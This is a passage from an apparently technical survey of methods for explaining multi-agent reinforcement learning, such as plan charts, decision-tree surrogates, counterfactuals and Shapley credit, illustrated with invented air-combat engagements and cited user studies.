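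In one search-and-rescue example with a flying robot and two ground robots, the first two steps produced 63 abstract situations and 577 transitions. The chart reduced these to a readable plan in which the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots clear an obstacle, and the flying robot puts out the fire. The method also handled simulated food gathering and a warehouse with 19 robots, and produced every chart in under a second.

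Boggess and colleagues showed 116 people either the chart or an animation of the same path. People answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with charts, compared with 0.9 with animations. They rated the charts as more complete, but their satisfaction and how well they felt they understood the team did not differ significantly between the two formats. As with the Pac-Man clips, asking people whether a summary helped is a poor substitute for testing what they learned.

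The same people also read written answers to questions such as "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" Boggess and colleagues produce the answers by finding the shortest logical formula that covers the situations where the robots do the task and excludes the others. Limiting the formula to the robots and features relevant to the task raised the score from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6. It also made the method practical for large teams, where the unrestricted version sometimes failed to finish within an hour.

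The most probable path may still be rare. The path in the search-and-rescue example has seven transitions between eight situations. If each transition had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path in only 21 percent of runs. The method also counts transitions separately, so it can join the start of one run to the end of another and produce a sequence that never happened in any single run.

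A chart of a fighter team would also be biased, because its path always ends in a completed mission. It would show how Blue wins but not how it loses, so a planner would need a second chart that ends in defeat.

### Teams without a central controller

If each aircraft decides for itself, there may be no single sequence of events to chart. Boggess and colleagues addressed this in their work on decentralised teams, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Boggess explains in the dissertation *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised methods treat all the agents' actions as one joint action, while decentralised methods start from a separate policy for each agent. The Swiss commander is closer to the decentralised case, since it chooses each aircraft's order from data on only part of the battle.

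The newer method builds a Hasse diagram, in which arrows point from earlier tasks to later ones. It starts from each agent's list of completed tasks. Each task becomes one point in the diagram, labelled with all the agents that completed it together, and an arrow leads from each task to the next one on the same agent's list. The algorithm then deletes every arrow that the others already imply. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, the diagram does not specify their order.

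Suppose an analyst records these tasks in one invented engagement:

- Blue 1 shakes off Red 2, shoots down Red 1 and regroups.
- Blue 2 shoots down Red 2 and regroups.
- Blue 3 shoots down Red 3 and regroups.

The diagram would have three separate chains that meet at "regroup", which would be labelled with all three aircraft. It would show that Blue 1 escaped before it attacked. But no arrow would connect Blue 1's escape to Blue 2's kill, the connection that matters for deciding whether Blue 1 acted as a decoy. The method treats agents as cooperating when they complete the same task together, and a decoy and a shooter perform different tasks.

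Boggess and colleagues proved that the diagram preserves the order of each agent's own tasks. They tested the method in four grid worlds, with agents trained either together or independently. For nine search-and-rescue robots, the diagram had 8 points, compared with 534 in a set of separate graphs for each robot. For a warehouse with 19 tasks, the diagram had 20 points and the separate graphs had 1,274.

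The comparison unfairly favours the diagrams, because each diagram covers one run and the separate graphs cover 100. In the task with nine robots, those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues' display shows users the three most frequent diagrams and how likely each one is, but here each would represent 1 percent of the runs. The researchers point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different arrow counts among them. However, two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different plans, so this is weak evidence that the robot team has only a few tactics.

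Twenty people answered questions about who does which task, how likely that is and in what order the tasks happen. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 right with the diagrams, shown as tables and written rules, and 3.1 with the separate graphs. Once again, they rated the diagrams as more complete than the graphs but otherwise about the same.

In a separate study, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour better, and took no longer, when written answers distinguished what *must* happen before a task from what *may* need to happen than when they lacked this distinction. But the method can produce answers with little useful information. For the warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer about when robots do a task contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones. Participants in both studies came from university mailing lists and were in their early twenties on average, so the results provide little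 evidence of how pilots would cope with either format.

### A StarCraft battle in 26 lines

Diagrams of this kind need a list of tasks, which a dogfight may not have. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the raw actions instead. This work is closer to combat than work on warehouse robots, and DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, supported it.

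Their method stores recorded battles in a model of episodic memory, which is people's memory of particular events. One network groups similar combinations of actions into events, and another groups similar sequences of events into episodes. The method then divides a battle into time intervals, retrieves what the team did in each one, selects the significant events and removes repetitions. A setting called vigilance controls how similar two events must be for the model to treat them as the same.

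Wai and colleagues tried this in two StarCraft II scenarios. In the simpler one, four siege tanks fought four identical tanks controlled by the game's own AI. In the other, the tanks also had to pass through eight strategic points to a target. They condensed one winning battle of 254 time steps into about 60 intervals. The printed summary has only 26 lines, presumably because neighbouring intervals with the same actions were merged. It describes the tanks heading east, turning north, attacking enemies 1, 2, 0 and 3 in turn, and then continuing to the target.

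The summary is much easier to follow than four streams of 254 actions, but it describes movements more than strategy. It shows the order in which the tanks attacked the enemies but not whether that order was planned. It also combines actions over two or more tanks. If an action appears only when at least two tanks share it, the same method would omit a single aircraft that breaks away, as Blue 1 does.

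In an online survey, people watched videos of five games in each scenario, with and without explanations, and rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement was 86.67 percent for the simpler scenario and 83.33 percent for the harder one. Wai and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and they did not test whether participants could answer questions about the tanks. People rated Boggess and colleagues' charts and animations similarly but learned twice as much from the charts, so high ratings alone are weak evidence that a summary works.

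### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Clips, charts and logbooks describe what a team did in recorded battles, while a surrogate policy also predicts what it would do in new ones. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A small tree for the commander might first test whether the nearest enemy is behind the aircraft and within 5 km. If so, the output is "defend". If not, the tree tests whether the ATA is below 60° and outputs "attack" or "engage" accordingly.

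To grow such a tree, a developer runs the neural policy many times and records each situation s and the action π(s). An algorithm then tries every question that compares an available measurement with a threshold, and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each branch ends in the most common action among the examples that reached it. The aim is the highest possible fidelity, but the algorithm picks one question at a time, so it may miss a better combination.

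Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for small teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, exchange messages and try to capture three stationary targets. Each tree learned from 100,000 recorded decisions, and the researchers measured fidelity on 20,000 others. These are their results for a team of five:

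| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Questions in each drone's tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not reported |
| 12 | 95.4% | not reported |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Increasing the tree's depth from 15 to 20 more than doubles its size but adds only 0.4 percentage points of fidelity. Nobody can take in the 1,800 questions in a depth-15 tree, let alone five trees of that size, but a single decision passes through at most 15 questions. A large tree can therefore explain a single decision and still be useless as a summary. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people auditing the drones look at small parts of the tree, of 8 to 15 questions each, that lead to likely collisions.

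The result also depends heavily on the measurements available to the tree. With the drones' 14 raw observations, fidelity at depth 15 was only 78.2 percent. It rose to 97.9 percent when the researchers supplied 50 measurements of their own design, such as the distance to the nearest target. For a fighter team, ATA, AA and "second enemy behind" would be obvious candidates, but a tactic based on something nobody thought to measure would be hard for the tree to copy.

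A reader can follow a short rule easily and still learn nothing about tactics. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) shows part of a rule-based policy for a video game with a ball, in which one rule subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the player's vertical position. The paper's own system, NEXUS, keeps its rules short by using them only at the top level, to choose among broader skills. This design is a reason to copy the commander, which has three orders, rather than the policies that move the rudder and throttle.

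*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead prunes a tree after training. Pruning makes trees easier to read, but it needs care in air combat because, if the only criterion is overall agreement, removing the branches for rare situations reduces it the least.

### A tree that is right 95 percent of the time

Suppose an analyst records an F-16's orders in 50 invented engagements of 200 orders each, and grows a small tree like the one above. It agrees with the commander on 95 percent of the orders:

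| Commander's order | Number | Tree agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7,600 | 7,540 | 99% |
| Engage | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Defend | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **9,500** | **95%** |

The defend orders occur in 20 of the engagements, in one run of 20 orders each. In three engagements, the enemy behind the aircraft is the nearest one, and the tree gets the whole run right. In the other 17, the nearest enemy is ahead and a second one is closing from behind, as in the worked engagement. The tree tests only for the nearest enemy, so it gets all 340 of these orders wrong. A test for the second enemy would have corrected them, but the algorithm would instead choose any test that corrected 341 harmless mistakes.

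Errors scattered at random would mostly last for one order, and the next order would often correct them. Twenty wrong orders in a row, just as the second enemy comes within gun range, can lead to the loss of the aircraft. Suppose the neural commander loses the aircraft in 3 of those 17 engagements, and the tree, giving the orders instead, would lose it in 12. If each also has two losses in the other engagements, the neural commander loses 10 percent of all engagements and the tree 28 percent.

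If the tree only explains and the neural commander keeps giving the orders, the tree's errors put no aircraft at risk, but they mislead the planner. According to the tree, the team ignores enemies behind it unless they are the nearest, but the commander usually responds to them.

One remedy is to count errors by how much they matter. Using the importance measure from HIGHLIGHTS as a weight gives

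F_I = Σ I(s) · 1[ g(s) = π(s) ] / Σ I(s),

where 1[ g(s) = π(s) ] equals 1 if the tree g agrees with the policy π in situation s, and 0 otherwise. If each defend order has an importance of 1.6 and every other order 0.1, the tree's fidelity falls from 95 to 65 percent. The weighted figure gives a better warning, although it depends on the same Q-values as the clips do.

Farooq and Iqbal show how little a high fidelity can guarantee on its own. If a tree disagrees with the policy in a fraction ε of decisions, and a run has H decisions, the probability that the policy reaches some bad outcome is at most

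p(tree) + H × ε.

For their drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so the second term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound gives no information. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point over 200 decisions, fidelity would have to be at least 99.995 percent.

They therefore compared the trees with the original networks in 10,000 simulated runs. The model built from the trees gave a collision rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the networks. The match was worse for teamwork. The model gave a 43.8 percent chance of capturing all three targets, while the networks captured all three in 48.2 percent of runs. About two thirds of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7 percent when it was close to hitting another. The same pattern might be more dangerous for a team of fighters, because aircraft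 in crowded airspace are also likely to be shot at.

*MAVIPER* (2022) addresses this problem during training. It grows all the agents' trees together, so that each tree accounts for the other agents' likely actions, and it samples more of the situations critical to how the agents interact. In three simple simulated environments, the resulting teams coordinated better than teams whose trees were grown separately. Chen, Milani and colleagues later developed HYDRAVIPER because earlier methods had gained computing efficiency by losing performance, or the reverse. Resampling would probably help the tree in the example, but only if the recordings contain enough engagements with a second enemy behind.

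### Path finding and a European air combat project

Decision trees have also attracted interest from the European defence industry. An EASN newsletter article, *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, presents a tree-extraction method as a milestone for the EU co-funded project of the same name (EICACS). The method is described in Thibault Lahire's *Interpretable Multi-Agent Path Finding via Decision Tree Extraction from Neural Policies*, which the conference-recording site Underline (2026) lists as a workshop paper at AAAI 2026.

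In multi-agent path finding, several agents have to reach their destinations without colliding. The method turns neural policies for this task into trees, which EASN promotes as "auditable rules" that would make drone swarms and uncrewed wingmen easier to trust and secure. The article gives no figures for the trees' size or fidelity, which an auditor would need first.

The task is a sensible choice because aircraft that fly together must always avoid each other. But standard path finding has no opponent, so a rule such as "give way to the drone on the right" can stay valid for years. In combat, an enemy who learns that Blue ignores a second aircraft behind it will send one there. The work is evidence of demand for readable policies in air combat, but much weaker evidence that trees can describe combat tactics.

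### What a commander's log can and can't show

A two-level system produces a summary of sorts without any extra method, because its commander expresses every decision as a word. This invented log covers 12 seconds around the worked engagement:

| Seconds | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Attack | Engage | Attack |
| 4–7 | Defend | Attack | Attack |
| 7–12 | Attack | Attack | Engage |

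The log contains the orders themselves, whereas a decision tree imitates them, so its record of the orders is exact. A planner can also use the log to find, for example, how long the average defend order lasts or which order tends to follow it.

Even this small table requires some editing of the order log. If the commander can give a new order every 0.15 seconds, a minute of combat with three aircraft produces 1,200 entries. Merging consecutive identical orders shortens the log, but not when an aircraft alternates rapidly between attack and engage. Reporting only the most common order in each second would shorten it further, but could delete a brief defend order.

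The totals give limited information about tactics. In three-against-three combat, the two commanders that Selmonaj and colleagues trained chose attack at very different rates but won almost equally often. Either the difference in orders hardly matters against such weak opponents, or the low-level policies fly in much the same way under both orders. The log doesn't record how the aircraft flew, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

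The names of the orders may also mislead. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* warns that two-level learning typically produces entangled skills. In the older Swiss system, for example, the fight policy sometimes fled. An analyst should therefore print the result beside each order, such as whether the distance to each enemy grew or shrank. This might show that Blue 1 moved away from Red 1 under the defend order while Red 2 came closer.

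The second row of the log may show teamwork, with Blue 1 drawing an enemy away while Blue 2 takes over the attack, or Blue 2 may just have had a good shot at that moment. A planner could check whether Blue 2 switches to attack more often just after Blue 1 starts to defend than at other times. Even that pattern wouldn't prove teamwork, because both orders could be responses to the same movement by Red 2.

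Combining the log with aircraft positions comes closer to explaining the orders. Suppose that over 1,000 engagements the commander orders an aircraft to defend in 35 percent of decisions when a second enemy is within 7 km behind it, and in 2 percent otherwise. That would make Red 2 a more likely reason for Blue 1's order. But the commander orders something else in 65 percent of such situations, so the second enemy's position can't be the whole reason. The enemy's speed, its height or a teammate's position might also determine the order, and all of these may vary together in the recordings. The log would record the same order whether the commander was responding to Red 2, to Blue 2 or to an accident of its training.

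## Asking what would have changed the decision or the outcome

The commander's log may show that defend orders usually come when an enemy is behind the aircraft, but it can't show whether Blue 1 would have kept attacking without Red 2. To find out, an analyst has to change one thing and see what happens. A counterfactual explanation uses such an experiment to state what would have had to differ for the decision or the outcome to change. Many are also contrastive, answering questions like "Why defend rather than attack?" *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) calls the behaviour to explain the *fact* and the alternative that the user had in mind the *foil*.

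An analyst could run three experiments on Blue 1's order:

- change the situation a little at a time until the commander gives a different order
- force an attack order and compare how the engagement ends
- remove Blue 2, or change what it does, and compare how the engagement ends

Changing the situation shows what the commander's decision depended on. Forcing an order or removing a teammate shows how that change affects the outcome, but this effect may have played no part in the commander's choice.

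### The smallest change that flips an order

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define a minimal counterfactual for the decision of a policy π in a situation s₀ as

s* = argmin d(s′, s₀), over all situations s′ with π(s′) ≠ π(s₀).

The counterfactual is the situation nearest to s₀ in which the policy acts differently. The distance d is the sum of the differences between numerical inputs, plus 1 for each categorical input (such as aircraft type) that differs. The algorithm queries the policy in every situation one small step from s₀, then two steps away, and so on. Because it queries the policy itself instead of a surrogate, surrogate errors can't affect the answer.

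The search also maps the region around s₀ in which the decision stays the same. In a simulated taxi task, a trained policy's decision to drive south held in 125 situations, while its decision to pick up a passenger held in only 3, which differed only in the passenger's destination. The small region for the pick-up makes sense because a pick-up works in only one place. In another grid task, a decision to move forward held in only 2 situations without a similar reason, and Elashkin and Grumberg considered it brittle. If Blue 1's defend order held only while Red 2 was between 5.9 and 6.1 km away, it would look more like an accident of training than a tactic.

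An exhaustive search works for grids but not for distances and angles, which can take any value. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell worked with ordinary classifiers and instead used gradients to minimise a combined penalty for changing the inputs and missing the desired output. The same method would work for the commander if the analyst has access to the network.

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures the size of a change. Suppose the commander would have ordered an attack if either Red 2 had been 1.5 km farther back or Blue 1's nose had been 8° closer to Red 1. If a kilometre and a degree each count as one unit, moving Red 2 is the smaller change. If the analyst divides each change by how much that quantity typically varies in combat, say 5 km and 45°, the changes become 0.30 and 0.18, and turning Blue 1 is smaller. With the first measure, a pilot would hear that the enemy behind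 was too close, and with the second, that Blue 1 was pointing too far away from the enemy ahead, so it is safer to report both.

### Alternatives that could really happen

Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their alternative situations may be impossible to reach from the original one. Some may also be inconsistent. For example, Blue 1 can't turn 8° towards Red 1 without also changing its angles to Red 2 and Blue 2. The remedy is to move or turn the aircraft in the simulator and have the simulator recalculate every measurement, instead of editing the commander's inputs directly.

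Even a consistent situation may be a long way off in flying time. An aircraft with the opposite heading differs in one number, but getting there takes a long turn. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present situation x to one where the policy chooses the desired action a′. They minimise

L(x, A, a′) = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a′).

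R is the number of actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. F is low if the policy would probably take those actions anyway. S is the share of simulations in which the policy does not choose a′ at the end, and α, β and γ are weights. In a user study, people understood and predicted an agent better with these counterfactuals than with ones from a generative network, which is trained to produce realistic examples.

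*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared such a network with three versions of RACCER on 100 decisions in a simulated bike-sharing system. After about 16 hours of training, the network produced each alternative in under a millisecond, but 18 percent of its alternatives were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. Its alternatives also changed 69 percent of the inputs on average, which makes it hard to tell which inputs matter. The RACCER versions search through the simulator, so they produced only possible alternatives, but each one took 35 to 191 seconds. The original version changed 31 percent of the inputs. The study did not test whether any of these explanations helped users.

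One version works forward in time and could show a pilot that Blue 1 will attack again once Red 2 has dropped back. Another works backward and could show an instructor that Blue 1 would still be attacking if it had not slowed down ten seconds earlier. Both vary only the actions of the agent they explain, so an analyst who wants to know what would have happened if Red 2 had flown elsewhere must move Red 2 separately.

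### Forcing a different order

Finding out what would have happened after another order takes a simulator and four steps:

1. Restore the state at the moment of the order, including any memory in the policies.
2. Change one thing, such as replacing "defend" with "attack".
3. Let every aircraft continue under its policy to the end of the engagement, and repeat this many times with different random numbers.
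4. Do the same without the change, and compare the results.

This is much like the procedure for estimating an existing commander's separate reward values, but here the analyst compares events such as losses and wins. The first step may require new software. For example, Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function to the bike simulator so it could start from any intermediate state.

In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, Kar and colleagues (2025) compared the actions a single fighter took with alternative actions. They built a two-dimensional simulator with Pygame, a toolkit for simple video games. The fighter had to reach a target and either fight or evade an enemy on the way. The fighter learned with a double deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses two networks to avoid overestimating Q-values. It completed its task in 82.5 percent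 of 1,000 test episodes.

To explain the aircraft's choices, Kar and colleagues drew a heat map of average rewards over 1,000 episodes. The diagonal shows the reward for the action the aircraft chose, and the other cells show the reward for each alternative. When the aircraft chose to shoot, shooting brought more reward than any alternative. Slowing down brought lower rewards, which the researchers took to mean it suited the conditions less well.

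The result for shooting is what a policy trained to pick the highest-value action should produce. Cells where an alternative does better than the chosen action would be more informative, because they point to mistakes. The low rewards for slowing down are harder to interpret, since the aircraft may slow down mainly when it is already in trouble. Kar and colleagues don't explain how they reran the alternatives. If the map counts only the reward at the next step, it leaves out most of an action's consequences. Its averages also can't explain any single decision.

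Forcing an agent to take an alternative action for a fixed time can produce unrealistic behavior. If the analyst makes Blue 1 attack for five seconds whatever happens, it will keep attacking even after Red 2 opens fire, which no sensible commander would order. The 2018 paper on contrastive explanations avoids this by building a second policy from the user's foil (the alternative they ask about). This policy follows the foil as well as it can but still selects actions in the agent's usual way, and a setting controls how long the foil applies.

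The stick and rudder allow too many alternatives to try one by one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimisation to search for alternative control inputs as close as possible to the real ones.

### "Why not this instead?"

People often ask why a whole team did or didn't do a task, rather than why one agent took a single action. Boggess and colleagues designed their 2022 method, which also charts who does what, to answer questions such as "Why don't the two ground robots remove the obstacle here?" As with "when" questions, the software looks for the shortest logical formula that fits. Here the formula must distinguish the present situation from those in which the robots did remove the obstacle. In one example, the answer is that neither robot detects the obstacle. The method took 57 milliseconds for a warehouse with 19 robots.

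*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) extended this to plans. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The software checks whether any path through its record of the team's behaviour contains these tasks in this order. If not, it looks for one by running the team again from the most promising situations. If it still finds none, it explains the first failure, corrects the plan as little as possible, and repeats this until the plan works. An explanation might be that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, or that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

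In a study with 88 people, participants correctly judged an average of 3.1 out of 4 new plans using these explanations, compared with 0.6 using those from an adapted single-agent method. But the single-agent method reported only the first failure in each plan, so it sometimes left out information that participants needed. The result shows the value of listing every failure more than that of this way of finding them.

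"Cannot" is also a strong word for what the software can establish. The experiments allowed ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each, so the software could easily miss a plan that the team follows once in a thousand runs. In air combat, "Blue 1 cannot attack before Blue 2 shoots down Red 2" might describe what the team usually does rather than what it is able to do. Boggess and colleagues later produced more careful answers for decentralised teams, using "may" conditions.

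*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the 2022 method's answers look like explanations of one event but describe likely paths. The method can also mistake a correlation for a cause. If all the recorded attacks took place above 3,000 metres and Blue 1 is at 2,800, the shortest formula might be "because Blue 1 is too low", even if the commander ignores height. Raising Blue 1 by 300 metres in the simulator and querying the commander again would reveal the mistake.

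### How much one aircraft mattered

Training methods for teams have long had to work out how much each member contributed. One idea is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent i had taken a default action cⁱ:

Dⁱ = r(s, **a**) − r(s, (**a**⁻ⁱ, cⁱ)),

where **a**⁻ⁱ stands for the actions of all the other agents. Amato describes a version that compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received without the agent. For a fighter, these are different questions. An aircraft that flies straight ahead still gives the enemy something to shoot at.

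Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to avoid both the choice of a default action and the extra simulations. Their method, COMA, trains a central critic to estimate the Q-value of the team's joint action. It then subtracts a baseline, which is the average Q-value over everything agent i might have done, weighted by how likely its policy was to do it:

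Advantageⁱ = Q(s, **a**) − Σₐ′ πⁱ(a′ | τⁱ) Q(s, (**a**⁻ⁱ, a′)).

Here τⁱ is the agent's own history of observations and actions. The other agents' actions stay fixed for that one step, and the Q-values reflect how all the agents would act afterwards. COMA clearly improved learning in StarCraft battles compared with other actor-critic methods.

The COMA advantage can mislead when used as an explanation. Suppose that the team's Q-value is 2.0 if Blue 1 attacks, 2.2 if it engages and 3.0 if it defends, and that the commander chooses these orders with probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The baseline is 2.81, so the advantage of defending is only 0.19, although defending is 1.0 better than attacking. If the commander always chose defend, the advantage would fall to zero. COMA measures whether an action was better than what the agent would typically do in that situation, which is useful for training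 but does not show how much the aircraft mattered.

Shapley values can divide the credit for an outcome among aircraft in the same way as they divide a decision among inputs. The players are now the aircraft, and the value of each group is Blue's chance of winning if only that group takes part. These invented figures are for the worked engagement:

| Blue aircraft taking part | Chance of winning |
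|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Blue 1 | 12% |
| Blue 2 | 6% |
| Blue 3 | 6% |
| Blue 1 and Blue 2 | 42% |
| Blue 1 and Blue 3 | 30% |
| Blue 2 and Blue 3 | 24% |
| All three | 60% |

Removing Blue 1 lowers the chance of winning by 36 points, removing Blue 2 by 30 and removing Blue 3 by 18. These add up to 84 points, more than the 60 to be shared among them, because each aircraft's contribution depends on the others and is partly counted more than once. The Shapley values are 26, 20 and 14 points, which add up to 60. An investigator who asks whether Blue could have won without Blue 2 needs the 30-point figure, because the Shapley value of 20, though a fair share of the credit, averages Blue 2's contribution over possible teams, most of which never flew.

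### Replacing an agent's actions with random ones

Chen and colleagues developed EMAI, a method for explaining trained teams of agents. They regard an agent as important at a given moment if the team's reward would change a lot when the agent acted at random. Testing this directly for every agent at every step would take too many simulations, so they train a second set of networks, one per agent, to decide when to replace an agent's action with a random one. These networks are rewarded for replacing more actions and penalized if the team's average reward moves away from its original level. The agents whose actions they rarely replace are the important ones. The method needs only the original agents' observations and actions, not their networks.

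The researchers tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At each step, they randomised the action of the agent rated most important and measured how much the team's reward changed. They divided this by the change from randomising the action of a randomly chosen agent, so a score of 1 means the ratings are no better than chance. EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34 and beat the three other methods in all seven tasks, by 11 to 118 percent. In a battle of 27 units against 30, two of the other methods scored below 1. EMAI picked out the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to half-surround the enemy.

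Because this test randomises actions just as the training does, a high score mainly shows that EMAI finds agents whose random actions lower the team's reward. In a second, more convincing test, Chen and colleagues replaced the actions of agents rated important with ones recorded in similar situations in successful games. In a football counter-attack, this raised the team's reward by 1.44 with EMAI's ratings and by at most 0.07 with other methods' ratings. Of 36 people who watched replays, 75 percent found EMAI's choices closer to human intuition and 58 percent found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy. These answers show that the explanations seem plausible but don't establish whether they are correct.

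None of the tasks involved aircraft. Random stick movements near the ground would probably make a fighter crash, so any low-flying aircraft would look important whatever its role in the fight. It would make more sense to randomise the commander's orders and leave the flying to the low-level policies. The Red aircraft in the Swiss three-dimensional system already fly this way.

### Three answers about Blue 1

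Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 simulations for each row of this table, each starting at the moment Blue 1 broke off. All the results are invented.

| Change | First order to Blue 1 | Blue 1 lost | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defend | 20% | 60% |
| Red 2 is 9 km behind instead of 6 km | Attack | 15% | 72% |
| Blue 1 has to attack for five seconds | Attack (forced) | 50% | 58% |
| Blue 2 is absent | Defend | 45% | 30% |
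| Blue 2 receives random orders | Defend | 24% | 54% |

Moving Red 2 farther away changes the order, so the commander broke off the attack because Red 2 was close. This test supports the pilot's first guess more directly than Red 2's Shapley share did, because it shows what the commander does when Red 2 is farther away. The test covers only this situation, with the other aircraft in their original positions.

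Forcing Blue 1 to attack would have made it much more likely to be lost, but would have lowered the team's win rate only from 60 percent to 58. A pilot flying with Blue would probably approve of the original order, while a mission planner might think Blue 1 gave up a good chance of a kill for nothing.

Without Blue 2, the commander still orders Blue 1 to defend, but Blue 1 is lost more than twice as often and the team's chance of winning halves. Blue 2 had a large effect on the outcome, presumably by shooting at Red 2, but Blue 1 would have broken off anyway. This is strong evidence that the commander was not using Blue 1 as a decoy for Blue 2, since a decoy is pointless without a teammate to shoot. An investigator who looked only at the win rates could easily conclude that Blue 1 was a decoy.

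Blue 2's importance also depends on what replaces it. The team loses 30 points without Blue 2 but only 6 when Blue 2 gets random orders, because its low-level policies still fly and shoot well. To find out whether Blue 2 mattered because of its shooting, the analyst could leave it in place and switch off its gun. If the commander receives no data on guns, Blue 1's first order can't change, so any difference in the results must come from what happens after that order.

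The 9 km in the second row also needs checking. If Red 3 is 8 km from Blue 1, moving Red 2 to 9 km makes Red 3 the second-closest opponent. The commander then receives Red 3's data instead of Red 2's, and its new order may be a response to Red 3. Trying 6.5, 7 and 7.5 km first would show whether the commander's order changes while Red 2 is still closer than Red 3.

### Reactions, luck and the simulator

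When Blue 1 is ordered to attack, Blue 2 may turn to help it and Red 2 may chase it, so part of the order's effect passes through other aircraft. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this part from the rest. Its method keeps the original action but makes all the agents act afterwards as they would have if that action had been different. The resulting change in the outcome is the part that passes through the agents' behaviour, and the remainder passes through the state of the world. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part among them.

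In one study, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overruled the AI at one step, the failed treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success. About 46 percent of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54 percent from the change in the patient's condition. An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), found that much of the effect of one agent's action often came from the behaviour of other agents. In air combat, separating effects this way could show whether a forced attack fails because Blue 1 is in a bad position or because Blue 2 responds badly. But it requires aircraft to repeat manoeuvres in situations where they no longer make sense, such as turning after an enemy that isn't there.

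The reactions are also only as realistic as the policies that produce them. Red's manoeuvres in the Swiss simulator are random. A skilled Red pilot might punish a forced attack far more often than 50 percent of the time, or might have been bluffing. Running the same experiment against different Red teams would show how much the answer depends on the opponent.

Averages over many runs describe what tends to happen, but an investigator may want to know whether Blue 1 would have survived in the engagement that took place, with the same luck. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that recorded data alone can't settle this question, because causal models that fit the same data can imply different answers. Answering it requires an extra assumption about how chance works. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but each shot uses one up, so if Blue 1 fires one extra shot, all the later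 numbers apply to different events. Giving each aircraft its own series of random numbers would reduce the problem.

Detecting a small difference in win rate takes many runs. With 1,000 runs per row, the standard error of the difference between win rates of 60 and 58 percent is about 2.2 points, so the analyst can't tell the two apart. Reducing it to half a point would take almost 20,000 runs per row. Calculating Shapley values for a team of ten aircraft requires simulating 1,024 different groups, or about a million runs at 1,000 per group, unless the analyst samples the groups.

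Every outcome in the table also depends on the simulator's physics. The gun in the Swiss system is so deadly that an aircraft with an enemy behind it is in extreme danger. With a less deadly gun, a forced attack might lose Blue 1 far less often and win more engagements. The same defend order would then look like a mistake.

This problem has much less effect when the analyst asks what would change the commander's order, because they only have to give the commander different data and read the resulting order. This works even with a recording of a real flight, which no one can restart. If the commander has a memory, moving Red 2 back by 3 km in a single instant would make the aircraft seem to jump, so the analyst should also alter Red 2's path over the preceding seconds.

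## Checking that an explanation is true and helps its user

An explanation of Blue 1's order may misdescribe the commander's policy, or it may be accurate and still not help a pilot predict what the team will do. Researchers therefore need one kind of test for whether the explanation matches the policy and another for how it affects people.

### Deleting what an explanation calls important

If an explanation picks out the inputs that matter, removing them should change the policy's behaviour a lot, and removing the others should change it little. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test an explanation's fidelity by removing a fixed number of the inputs or situations it selects and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall gives the explanation a higher score.

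For a single decision, an analyst can also check the size of each share. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives as

INFD = E[ ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ].

Here s(x) is the policy's output for the inputs x, such as the probability of "defend". I is the change the analyst subtracts from the inputs, and φ is the list of shares. The product φ · I is the drop in probability predicted from the shares, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. E averages the squared error over all the changes tried, so a perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

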